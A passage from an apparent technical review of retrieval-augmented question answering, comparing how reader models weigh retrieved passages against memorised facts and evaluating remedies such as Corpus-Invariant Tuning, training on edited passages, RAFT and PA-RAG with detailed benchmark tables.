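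The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. A reader memorises a lot when its training passages often lack the answer, and much less when they usually contain it. It is still unclear whether many passages would also keep the ratio low in an 11-billion-parameter reader. Chen and colleagues expect their result not to hold for models that store substantially more.

### When only some passages change

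After a real event, a datastore usually contains both old and new text. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues edited half of the passages that contained the answer. The reader trained with 100 passages then gave the old answer to 52% of the questions and the new one to 25%, although both answers appeared in the same number of passages. They conclude that the reader relies on its memory when the passages are evenly split.

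Another of their results complicates this, because the old answer still made up 62% of the old and new answers combined on questions whose answers never occurred in training, compared with 71% on familiar ones. Memories from fine-tuning therefore can't explain most of the preference. Memories from pretraining might explain it, or the edited passages may have been less convincing than the originals.

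The reader also depended on a few passages. On average, 16.7 of the 100 passages contained the answer. When Chen and colleagues edited all of these except the three with the most attention, the reader still gave the old answer to 69% of the questions. It could have copied that answer from the three unedited passages, so the share of old answers doesn't measure memory in this test.

A reader's confidence is a poor warning sign. The probability it assigned to the correct answer fell in only about half the cases after partial edits on Natural Questions.

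A low ratio doesn't show that a reader understands the text, either. In another test, Chen and colleagues negated the verb instead of changing the answer, so "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" became "did not win". When they negated every sentence containing the answer, the reader with 100 passages still gave the original answer 71% of the time. It was copying a date of the right kind regardless of what the sentence meant.

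### When the old answer is reasonable

Human judges found 84% of the standard edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. Many of the fluent edits are still absurd. One makes Taiwan an enemy of the United States in the First World War. Longpre and colleagues also tried deliberately nonsensical edits, such as one in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, readers kept the old answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

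They acknowledge that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage. The ratio counts every old answer as memorisation, whether the reader ignored the passage or processed it and rejected the false statement. Some resistance to false text is useful in a system that searches the open web.

Answers that have really changed make a fairer test than random replacements. Chen and colleagues took 55 questions whose answers had changed over time and put the updated answers into the old passages. The reader gave 8 old answers and 32 new ones, so 20% of these answers were old. With random replacements on questions from the same set, the share was about 11%. Implausible edits therefore can't be the only reason readers keep old answers. But the sample is tiny, and all but three of the answers had appeared in training.

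Whether a model should follow a document also depends on what the user asks for. A summary should give the document's answer even if it is wrong, but a model asked to check the document needs to notice the mistake.

### How chat models handle conflicts

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five chat models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each question was paired with one false sentence, such as the claim that David Nutter directed *Supercock* (the director was Gus Trikonis). In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it first answered without the sentence, then saw it and answered again. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the models were told which source to use.

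| Model | False sentence alone, % following it | After giving its own answer, % | Told to use only the document, % | Told to use its own knowledge, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

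Without other instructions, these models nearly always follow the text. They answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any document, so the text didn't always override a correct memory. But in a version that only reminded the models of their earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right.

Models resisted the false sentence more when they had already written their own answer, especially on well-known facts. Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of questions on the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% on the most-viewed. Part of this resistance may come from staying consistent with the earlier reply, which is also text in the prompt. DeepSeek followed the false sentence 53.4% of the time, but it kept its own answer in only about 21% of cases because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.

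In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used longer and more varied passages. They found questions that a model answered the same way across several wordings. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, for example, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

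When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with absurd contradictions than with agreeing passages. So GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on the passage when told to use its memory, and vice versa.

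This looks very different from GPT-5.5's 6.1% in the table. The newer model may be better at following the instruction, but the tests also differ. Jeripity Venkata used a single sentence and warned that it might contain errors, while Sun and colleagues used whole passages and questions with more than one defensible answer. For such questions, a plausible passage may be a good reason to change one's answer.

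Conflicts also affect grading. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers against a reference and found that it sometimes rejected an answer that was correct according to the passage but false in reality. On 50 examples, its agreement with human judges was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. If a study uses a language model to count old and new answers, facts the judge has memorized can therefore skew the counts.

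### Changing the wording

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran a simpler test on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all models and types of fact. This agrees with the T5 results.

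They also asked the questions without any false statement, to measure how much each model remembered. In the Pythia family, the share of correct answers rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so their failure to give remembered authors when shown a false statement shows only that they had stored none. At least part of the effect of size comes from larger models having more facts to recall.

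A ratio measured with one wording describes a model poorly, because small changes in wording had large effects. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital over the false one. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the remembered capitals 95% of the time. The false statement was the same in both prompts, but "Of course" may signal that the answer is common knowledge. All 31 models gave the false answer more often when a longer passage supported it. The tests left out the usual chat format and limited answers to ten tokens, so the exact figures may not hold in ordinary use.

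The type of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context is less likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed, and that these traits predict the model's behaviour better than popularity does. That would be a problem for the prime minister question, since changing facts most need a retriever. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry didn't. But those questions were mostly about stable facts, and the edit counts covered the whole entry instead of the one fact in question.

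### Copying and recall inside the model

Some researchers look for the two routes inside the network. Much of this work concerns attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of heads that can copy earlier text. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. When a token appears again, the second head uses these records to find what followed it the first time and predicts the same continuation. If the text has already contained "Prime Minister Burnham", this mechanism raises the probability of "Burnham" after the next "Prime Minister", even if the name never occurred in training.

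Other heads help with recall. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that in 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2 extracted a fact about a subject, the parameters of some head linked the subject to the right attribute. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers, so recall doesn't depend on one small part of the network.

The two routes compete when the text contradicts a stored fact. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed that strengthening or weakening certain attention heads changes how often a model gives the true answer instead of the false one in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated which answer each layer favoured by converting its internal state into word probabilities. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

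*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) studies Atlas, a model trained together with its retriever. Farahani and Johansson kept only facts that Atlas could answer both with and without a passage, so a lack of stored knowledge couldn't explain why it copied from the passage. They ran Atlas on an original passage and an edited one, then transferred the internal state at one point in the network from one run to the other. If the transfer moves the output towards the edited answer, that part of the network contributes to copying.

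Their results suggest that Atlas first checks whether the passage is relevant and then copies from it. Early layers mainly process the subject and the relation, such as "Sweden" and "capital", while later layers increasingly process the candidate answer. When asked for the capital of Sweden, Atlas answered "Milan" if the passage called Milan the capital of Sweden, and "Stockholm" if it called Milan the capital of Italy. But the check is crude, since Atlas also answered "Milan", with a probability of 0.98, when the passage said only that Milan had become well known in Sweden.

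This doesn't yet let developers reliably tell where an answer came from by inspecting the network. Farahani and Johansson warn that models without retrieval training may judge relevance differently. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes earlier work that sorted heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", but points out that studying heads in isolation misses how they interact. The labels may also be unstable. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that a head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly.

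## Training the reader to rely on retrieved text

Developers can train the reader to use retrieved passages. They can discourage it from storing what the passages contain, as Zhang and colleagues do with Corpus-Invariant Tuning (CIT), or train it on passages that contradict what it has stored. Some developers with a fixed set of documents do the opposite and make the reader memorise part of them.

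### A penalty on learning the passages

CIT adds a penalty to the usual loss on the final answer. For a question with retrieved passages C, the penalty is

L_CIT = Σ_{c ∈ C} (log p_φ(c) − log p_φ₀(c))²

Here p_φ(c) is the probability that the reader gives to the text of passage c with its current weights φ, and p_φ₀(c) is the probability it gave with its original weights φ₀, before this training began. The full objective is

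L = L_QA + α · L_CIT

where L_QA is the loss on the answer and α sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the probability of a passage, Zhang and colleagues hide 15% of it and have the reader fill the gaps.

Suppose a passage names Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the original reader fills the passage's gaps correctly with probability 0.1. If training raises this probability to 0.4, its logarithm rises by 1.39. The square of that is 1.92, so with α = 0.2 the penalty adds 0.38 to the loss. The reader avoids this penalty if it learns to find "Starmer" in the passage without getting better at predicting the passage itself.

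### After an update to Wikipedia

Zhang and colleagues trained Atlas-XL with and without the penalty. They used copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018. The table shows exact match.

| Wikipedia in training | Wikipedia in the test | Natural Questions, no penalty | Natural Questions, CIT | TriviaQA, no penalty | TriviaQA, CIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
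| 2017, then 2018 | 2018 | 59.5 | 61.6 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| 2018 | 2018 | 62.2 | | | |

On Natural Questions, swapping in the newer Wikipedia lowers the ordinary model's score by 1.9 points. Annotators wrote the reference answers in 2018, so the newer copy should fit them better, and a system that depended only on its passages should have improved. With the penalty, the score falls by only 0.3 points.

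Further training on the 2018 copy helps both versions, but the ordinary model still scores 2.7 points below one that used the 2018 copy from the start. CIT recovers 2.1 of those points. The gains on TriviaQA are much smaller, at 0.4 and 0.6 points. Natural Questions has 3,610 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and part of a 2-point gain could be chance.

This test is also milder than the prime minister example. Zhang and colleagues used the same questions and reference answers with both copies of Wikipedia, so the model never trained on an answer that later became wrong, as "Starmer" did.

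### In unfamiliar domains

For the second test, Zhang and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and tested on RobustQA, a benchmark covering eight domains. Each domain has its own questions and document collection, ranging from about 58,000 documents for finance to 15.6 million for biomedicine. They report F1 scores.

| Domain | Atlas-XL | Atlas-XL with CIT | Atlas-base | Atlas-base with CIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
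| Web search | 61.0 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 60.9 |
| Biomedical | 41.2 | 43.7 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Writing | 36.7 | 37.0 | 27.3 | 32.3 |
| Lifestyle | 32.0 | 33.8 | 23.8 | 26.7 |
| Recreation | 27.9 | 28.1 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Science | 24.8 | 26.9 | 18.3 | 23.6 |
| Technology | 22.2 | 22.2 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Finance | 19.9 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 15.5 |
| Mean | 33.2 | 35.4 | 28.3 | 30.5 |

The mean rises by 2.2 points at both sizes, but web search accounts for about 60% of the gain for Atlas-XL. Without that domain, its average gain is 1.0 point. Atlas-XL's unpenalised score of 61.0 on web search may be unusually low. It is barely above that of the much smaller Atlas-base, and Flan-T5-XL, which also has 3 billion parameters, scores 70.9 without CIT. The results for Atlas-base are more convincing because the gains are spread over several domains.

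Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps most where a domain overlaps with Wikipedia, because old Wikipedia knowledge can interfere there. They say the overlap is large for lifestyle, for example, and small for biomedicine. The results for Atlas-base fit this explanation, with gains of 2.9 points on lifestyle and 0.3 on biomedicine. But Atlas-XL gains less on lifestyle (1.8 points) than on biomedicine (2.5 points).

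Training in the new domain makes far more difference than the penalty. Training Atlas-XL on biomedical questions raises its biomedical score from 41.2 to 68.8, still slightly below the 69.7 of a model trained only on those questions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on each RobustQA domain and tested it on every other one. They divided each score by the score of a model trained on the target domain. With α = 0.1 this ratio rose for most pairs of domains, and with α = 0.3 it rose for all of them. The ratio can also rise because the score of the model trained on the target domain falls, so the absolute scores in the table are easier to interpret.

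Strengthening the penalty improved generalisation only up to α = 0.2 for the Wikipedia update and α = 0.3 for new domains, after which generalisation declined. Zhang and colleagues think too strong a penalty stops the reader from learning facts that are useful in every corpus. It could also simply make the task harder for the reader to learn.

### Is less memorising the reason?

The results show that the penalty helps somewhat, but it is harder to establish that it does so by reducing memorisation, and that memorisation caused the original problem.

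To remove the retriever from the comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave readers the correct passages from the 2018 Wikipedia. The reader trained on the 2017 copy and then the 2018 copy scored 63.6%, against 65.2% for the one trained only on the 2018 copy. This 1.6-point difference is smaller than the 2.7-point gap between the full systems, so the reader's handling of correct passages does not fully explain that gap. The other 1.1 points may be an indirect effect of memorising, since a reader that has memorised the answers gives its retriever a weaker training signal.

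They also found that 76.3% of the wrong answers from the reader that had started with the 2017 copy overlapped with the correct passages from 2017, compared with 30.2% for the other reader. They conclude that memorising is the main cause of poor generalisation. As a share of all questions, however, the first reader gave wrong answers that matched the old text about 28% of the time, and the second about 11%. These shares differ by 17 points, but the readers' accuracy differed by only 1.6, so most of the extra matches must have replaced other wrong answers. The old corpus clearly influenced which mistakes the reader made, but it had much less effect on how many it made.

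The form of the penalty leaves another explanation open. Because the change is squared, a fall in a passage's probability from 0.1 to 0.025 is penalised as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.4, so CIT also keeps the reader from forgetting what it could do before. Forgetting is a real possibility because L_QA covers only the answer, which means ordinary training never directly rewards the reader for predicting a passage. A reader trained only on short answers may well get worse at filling gaps in text. Training also lasted only 500 steps. Even if the batch size of 8 applied separately to each of the four GPUs, training covered at most 16,000 of the 79,168 questions, which limits how many answers the model could have memorised. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the probabilities mostly rose or fell without the penalty. A version that penalised only rises would help to separate the two explanations.

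The probability of a passage is also only a proxy for the knowledge that matters. A reader can learn to answer "Starmer" whenever it sees the prime minister question, without becoming better at predicting any passage about him. Calderon and colleagues found that a model can also store a text without being able to answer questions about it. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) reports that it was ineffective to train on documents with extra weight on the words that answer later questions, but that training on questions before the documents worked much better.

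Removing the passages would be a more direct test, but Zhang and colleagues report no closed-book score after CIT. Their only closed-book results are for the version of Atlas-XL they trained without a retriever. They don't report a memorisation ratio either, so it is unclear how much less a reader trained with CIT remembers.

The best evidence for their account comes from the retriever. With CIT, recall@10 on Natural Questions rose from 79.7% to 85.2%, and recall@40, which covers all 40 passages the reader receives, rose from 88.4% to 91.5%. Yet exact match on the original corpus rose by only 0.1 points. This would be expected if the penalty made the model rely less on the reader's memory and more on the retriever. The share of the reader's answers that appeared in the 40 passages also rose, from 66.9% to 69.1%. But about 31% of its answers still appeared in none of them, whereas Chen and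 colleagues found only 3.4% for a similar reader with 100 passages.

A better retriever can't be the whole explanation, though. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze the retriever and applied the penalty to Llama 2 7B. After the switch from the 2017 to the 2018 Wikipedia, the model scored 57.7% on Natural Questions with the penalty and 54.2% without it. This 3.5-point gain is twice that of Atlas-XL in the same test, and all of it must come from the reader. No independent group appears to have repeated any of these experiments.

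### Training on edited passages

Longpre and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in 2021, using the edited passages from their conflict tests. Whenever a retrieved training passage contained the answer, they added a copy with a different answer and trained the reader to give the new one. This enlarged the training set by about a quarter. If the answer is Germany in one copy of a passage and Taiwan in another, the reader can get both right only by reading the passage.

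| Questions | Memorisation ratio before, % | After, % | Exact match before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| New questions, answers not seen in training | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

With unedited passages, exact-match accuracy fell by 6 points on the training questions, as one would expect if the reader had stopped relying on memorised answers. It rose by 7.1 points on new questions with unseen answers and by 4.4 on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, which the reader hadn't trained on.

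These gains are larger than most of CIT's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because this reader trained with a single passage per question and the test bypassed the retriever. The ratio for unseen answers was already close to zero, so there were hardly any old answers to eliminate. The reader probably became better at finding an unfamiliar answer in a passage, and the extra training examples may have helped too.

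In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit can be narrow. They added edited passages equal to 10% of the original data to Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. Llama 2 7B became better at following false biographies, which resemble the edited passages. It didn't improve when asked to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that the edited examples discouraged factually correct answers. When the edited passages made up only 1% of the data, SQuAD accuracy didn't change significantly, but the benefit was also small.

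### Reliance on the text can fade during training

Goyal and colleagues also tested models at different points in instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a language model to respond to requests. They measured how often each model followed a passage that contradicted its knowledge. For Llama 2 7B, this rate rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. One would expect a steady rise, since many requests come with a text to work from. The rate also rose and then fell with two other model families and two other instruction sets, and even when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer.

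Goyal and colleagues explain this by dividing the training examples into two kinds. In the first, the model can't answer without the text, as when it is asked which instrument somebody called Emmy played. In the second, the text repeats what the model already knows, such as that Einstein played the violin. Early in training, the first kind has the highest loss, so it dominates the updates and teaches the model to attend to the text. Once the model handles those examples well, most of the remaining improvement comes from the second kind, where the model can lower its loss by using its memory. They prove that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer.

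The effect doesn't depend on learning the specific facts in the test. Even when every training example that mentioned a country or its capital was removed, the model became less likely to accept a false capital. It had shifted towards answering from memory in general, including from facts it had learned in pretraining. A penalty on learning new passages wouldn't directly prevent this shift.

Filtering the data worked better. Goyal and colleagues removed the 25% of examples whose responses the model could predict most easily without the text. When the model was trained on the rest, its reliance on the text barely fell on both Alpaca and SQuAD. But on Alpaca, standard benchmark scores were lower than with the full data. Filtering also requires a dataset that stores the text and the request separately, and many instruction sets don't.

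Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, kept all the examples and used a special token to mark those that depend on a text. Such examples were rare in all three instruction sets they examined. Their results with the marker were consistently better on SQuAD and on a test of finding a sentence in a long document.

### Leaving the passages out of the loss

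A chat model writes its response as a continuation of everything before it, so developers can choose whether to train it to predict the passages as well as the answer. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues compared these options, which comes close to testing the idea behind CIT. According to an earlier version, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), they put a relevant passage before each training response and calculated the loss only on the response. In the comparison version, they calculated the loss on the passage too.

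The model that had also learned to predict the passages did better when it answered without them, and worse when it had them. This supports the assumption that learning the text of passages builds up memory and weakens reading. The other model read better, but without passages it did about as well as a model with ordinary instruction tuning, or worse. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping both models and choosing between them according to whether a passage is available.

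With passages, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.5% accuracy over 11 question sets when trained on the response alone, compared with 57.7% after ordinary instruction tuning. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 72.3% on a version of Natural Questions with conflicting passages, but fell from 48.0% to 46.2% on the ordinary version. Training also worked better with passages that agreed with what the model already knew than with false or invented ones. Average accuracy was 59.2% with the original passages, 53.6% with false ones and 49.1% with invented ones. This seems to conflict with the filtering result of Goyal and colleagues, but they measured whether a model follows false text, while on most of these 11 sets the true answer is scored as correct.

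Developers of search agents also leave retrieved text out of the loss. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that otherwise the agent learns to generate search results instead of when and how to search. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), leaving out the retrieved text raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's average score on seven question sets from 34.5 to 36.1. *Search-R1* (2025) also reports better results, along with more stable training. These experiments don't show whether the agents memorised less.

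### Should a reader always follow the text?

Several methods from 2025 train models to be "faithful", meaning that their answers follow the text they receive. In *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025), a model generates its own training examples, some with faithful answers and some with answers that ignore the text. Training then pulls the model's internal representations of the faithful answers together and pushes the unfaithful ones away. On two sets of knowledge conflicts, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters followed the text 6.2% more than with the best competing method. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes reinforcement learning methods such as CANOE, which rewards responses that the retrieved passages support, and methods that need no training, such as changing next-token probabilities to favour the retrieved text. The latter avoid fine-tuning, which *FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes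 as expensive and often hard to transfer to another model.

A high faithfulness score is desirable only if the retrieved text is reliable. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned models rejected a brief, unsupported false statement more often, and sometimes gave neither the true answer nor the false one. The paper describes this as sensible caution, whereas Goyal and colleagues consider it a failure. When a coherent passage supported the false answer, models followed the passage 88% to 100% of the time, both before and after tuning. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that instruction tuning usually makes models less likely to follow text that contradicts them, although Qwen3-8B became 18.1% more likely to follow it.

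If most models already follow a coherent passage, training them to rely on text even more could do harm. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study of six language models in which, in over 60% of cases, adding an irrelevant passage made the model drop an answer it had learned. Sun and colleagues warn against enforcing reliance on the text in every task, and recommend methods that balance the text with the model's learned knowledge as it answers.

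### Withholding the right passage on purpose

A company that answers questions about its own manuals knows in advance which documents matter. For this situation, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, train the reader to use retrieved passages and also to memorise some of the answers. (This is a different team from the one behind CIT.) The recipe for Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning has four steps:

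1. Collect questions and find the document that answers each one.
2. For a share P of the questions, give the reader that document together with four irrelevant ones.
3. For the remaining questions, give it only irrelevant documents, so that it has to memorise the answer.
4. Train it to write out its reasoning, with quotations from the right document, before the answer.

The next table shows accuracy for Llama 2 7B. The last three columns give results on tests of whether the model can write correct calls to software libraries from their documentation.

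| Training | Documents in the test | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Questions and answers | No | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and answers | Yes | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT without the reasoning | Yes | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| RAFT | Yes | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

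RAFT has the best score in four of the five columns, but its advantage has several sources. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, a model trained only on questions and answers does nearly as well without documents. On Hugging Face, RAFT has to write out its reasoning to beat that model. The near-zero scores on HotpotQA are mostly due to answers in the wrong style, as Zhang, Patil and colleagues acknowledge for the untrained model.

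The evidence for withholding the right document during training is mixed too. The best value of P, the share of training questions that come with the right document, was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset, and at 100% the document is never withheld. The test questions in this experiment always came with the right document, so any benefit from withholding it in training can't come from memory making up for a failed search, which is the most obvious reason to memorise.

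In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) tested that case with a real retriever. They used two technical books published in 2024, after the training cutoff of their model, Mistral 7B. The table shows results for the first book, measured as the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer.

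| System | Right document found | Right document missed | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with retrieval | 76.1 | 57.7 | 68.9 |
| Trained on questions and answers, no retrieval | 70.3 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| RAFT | 73.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| PA-RAG | 80.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

On the first book, RAFT gained 9.3 points when the retriever missed the right document and lost 3.1 when the retriever found it. At those rates, RAFT raises the overall score only if the retriever fails on more than a quarter of the questions, and here it failed on about 39%. On the second book, RAFT gained 2.9 points on failed searches and 0.4 on successful ones. RAFT also lowered the model's average on general benchmarks by about 5 points for both books.

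Bhushan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way RAFT assigns each question either a useful set of documents or a useless one. To show this, they trained a model with only irrelevant passages for chapters 1 to 3 of the first book, and always with relevant ones for chapters 4 and 5. Training had not required the model to memorise chapters 4 and 5, so it scored 68.1 on them when retrieval failed, compared with 75.0 for their own method. It had also learned to ignore passages about chapters 1 to 3, so it scored 76.0 on them when retrieval succeeded, compared with 79.9 for their method.

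The PA-RAG method generates about five differently worded answers to each training question and randomly pairs each one with relevant or irrelevant passages, so the reader is trained both to find a fact in the passages and to recall it from memory. PA-RAG does better than RAFT whether or not the retriever succeeds, and it lowers general benchmark scores by only 1.2 points on the first book. Most of the improvement comes from the extra answers, since the overall score falls from 77.6 to 72.0 without them.

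Memorising brought no benefit when the model probably already knew the material. On a test of 50 questions about Wikipedia articles, RAFT did worse than the original Mistral, and PA-RAG did about as well. Both methods assume that the documents stay the same, and neither team tested what happens when a new edition of a manual changes a setting.

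## New questions, changed facts and new domains

A system trained on a fixed set of manuals gets mostly predictable questions. Other systems must also handle questions that weren't in the training data, facts that have changed since training, and documents from unfamiliar fields. These shifts affect the retriever and the reader differently, so a remedy for one shift may do little for another.

### Questions nobody asked in training

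Many questions in standard test sets are near-copies of training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, had annotators compare 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets with similar training questions. In the Natural Questions sample, 32.5% of the test questions repeated a training question, usually with only a word or two changed. For example, the test set included "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set included "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Across the whole Natural Questions test set, 63.6% of the answers also appeared in the training set.

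The table gives exact match on Natural Questions for each kind of question.

| System | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, unseen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, 100 passages | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5 with 11 billion parameters, closed-book | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

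T5 does best on repeated questions, so memorising works well when users keep asking the same things. But its accuracy falls by 88% between the first column and the last, compared with 52% for Fusion-in-Decoder. BART, a smaller closed-book model, answers almost no questions whose answers it didn't see in training. Its overall score of 26.5% is slightly below the 26.7% scored by a program that only copies answers from the training set.

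Memorising probably doesn't explain all of the drop. Common answers, such as countries and whole numbers, have usually occurred in training, so the questions in the last column tend to have rarer answers. Retrieval also doesn't always do better on these questions. On WebQuestions, T5 answered 22.0% of them correctly and RAG 21.1%. That dataset mostly asks about well-known subjects, which T5's pretraining text probably covered.

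In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) studied what makes a new question hard. They split each question into parts, such as the question word, the verb and the names. Some questions combine parts that all occurred in training, but never in the same question. Others name a person, place or thing that no training question mentioned.

| Natural Questions items | Recall@100 | Fusion-in-Decoder, exact match | T5 closed-book, exact match |
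|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | 92.0 | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| New combination | 82.4 | 40.0 | 17.5 |
| New name | 83.1 | 47.7 | 12.6 |

T5 did badly on both kinds of new question. More than half of its answers to these questions also occurred in the training set, and T5 often seemed to take its answer from a superficially similar question.

Fusion-in-Decoder does better, but its accuracy is still 39 points lower on new combinations than on repeated questions. Assuming the reader can be right only when a passage contains the answer, it succeeds on 86% of the repeated questions for which it has such a passage, and on 49% of the new combinations. If its success rate had stayed at 86%, the drop in recall would have lowered its accuracy by only about 8 points. The other 31 points come from the reader, or from passages that contain the answer by coincidence.

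Liu and colleagues found examples of both problems. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, the reader answered 2.2 million, the number of farms. The correct figure, 3.2 million, was in another passage from the same article. They also found that in passages for new combinations, the answer often appears far from the words that would link it to the question.

Unfamiliar names cause less trouble for the reader. In a test of 100 questions, replacing the unfamiliar name with a familiar one in both the question and the passages left 73% of the answers unchanged, and some of the changes came from errors in the replacement. A reader can apparently work with a name it has never seen if the passage provides enough context.

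Reading many passages together seems to help most with new questions. Fusion-in-Decoder beats RAG by about 10 points on both new combinations and new names, but by only 3 on repeated questions. It is also a larger model and reads more passages, so its design may not explain the whole gain. Fusion-in-Decoder could answer hardly any questions when Liu and colleagues gave it random passages, so it was using the text, unlike the system that wrote equally good long answers from random paragraphs.

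### Facts that have changed

When a fact changes, the obvious remedy is to replace the datastore. Izacard and colleagues tested this with facts that differed between 2017 and 2020, such as Theo Walcott's football club (Arsenal, then Everton). They fine-tuned Atlas on 248 questions using one year's answers and Wikipedia. Then, without changing the weights further, they asked it 806 other questions using either year's Wikipedia.

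| Answers used in training | Wikipedia in the test | Gave the 2017 answer, % | Gave the 2020 answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 |

Replacing the index raised the share of 2020 answers that the retrieval-augmented model got right from 1.5% to 53.1%. A closed-book T5 of the same size got only 3.6% right, even after training on other answers from that year, probably because its pretraining text was older.

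Even with the 2020 Wikipedia, the outdated reader's accuracy was 7.4 points lower than that of the reader trained on 2020 answers, and it gave almost three times as many old answers. It can't have learned these old answers in fine-tuning, because the test used different questions. Perhaps the 2017 answers often agreed with what Atlas had learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning on them trained it to answer from memory. The 2020 answers would more often have contradicted what it had learned, and so trained it to use the retrieved text.

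A newer index can also seem to hurt accuracy when the reference answers are old. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on Natural Questions with five copies of Wikipedia. Exact match was 64.0% with the copy from December 2018, close to when Google users asked the questions, and 59.6% with the copy from December 2021. For example, the reference answer for when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham is 2018, so a system that correctly gives a later year gets no credit.

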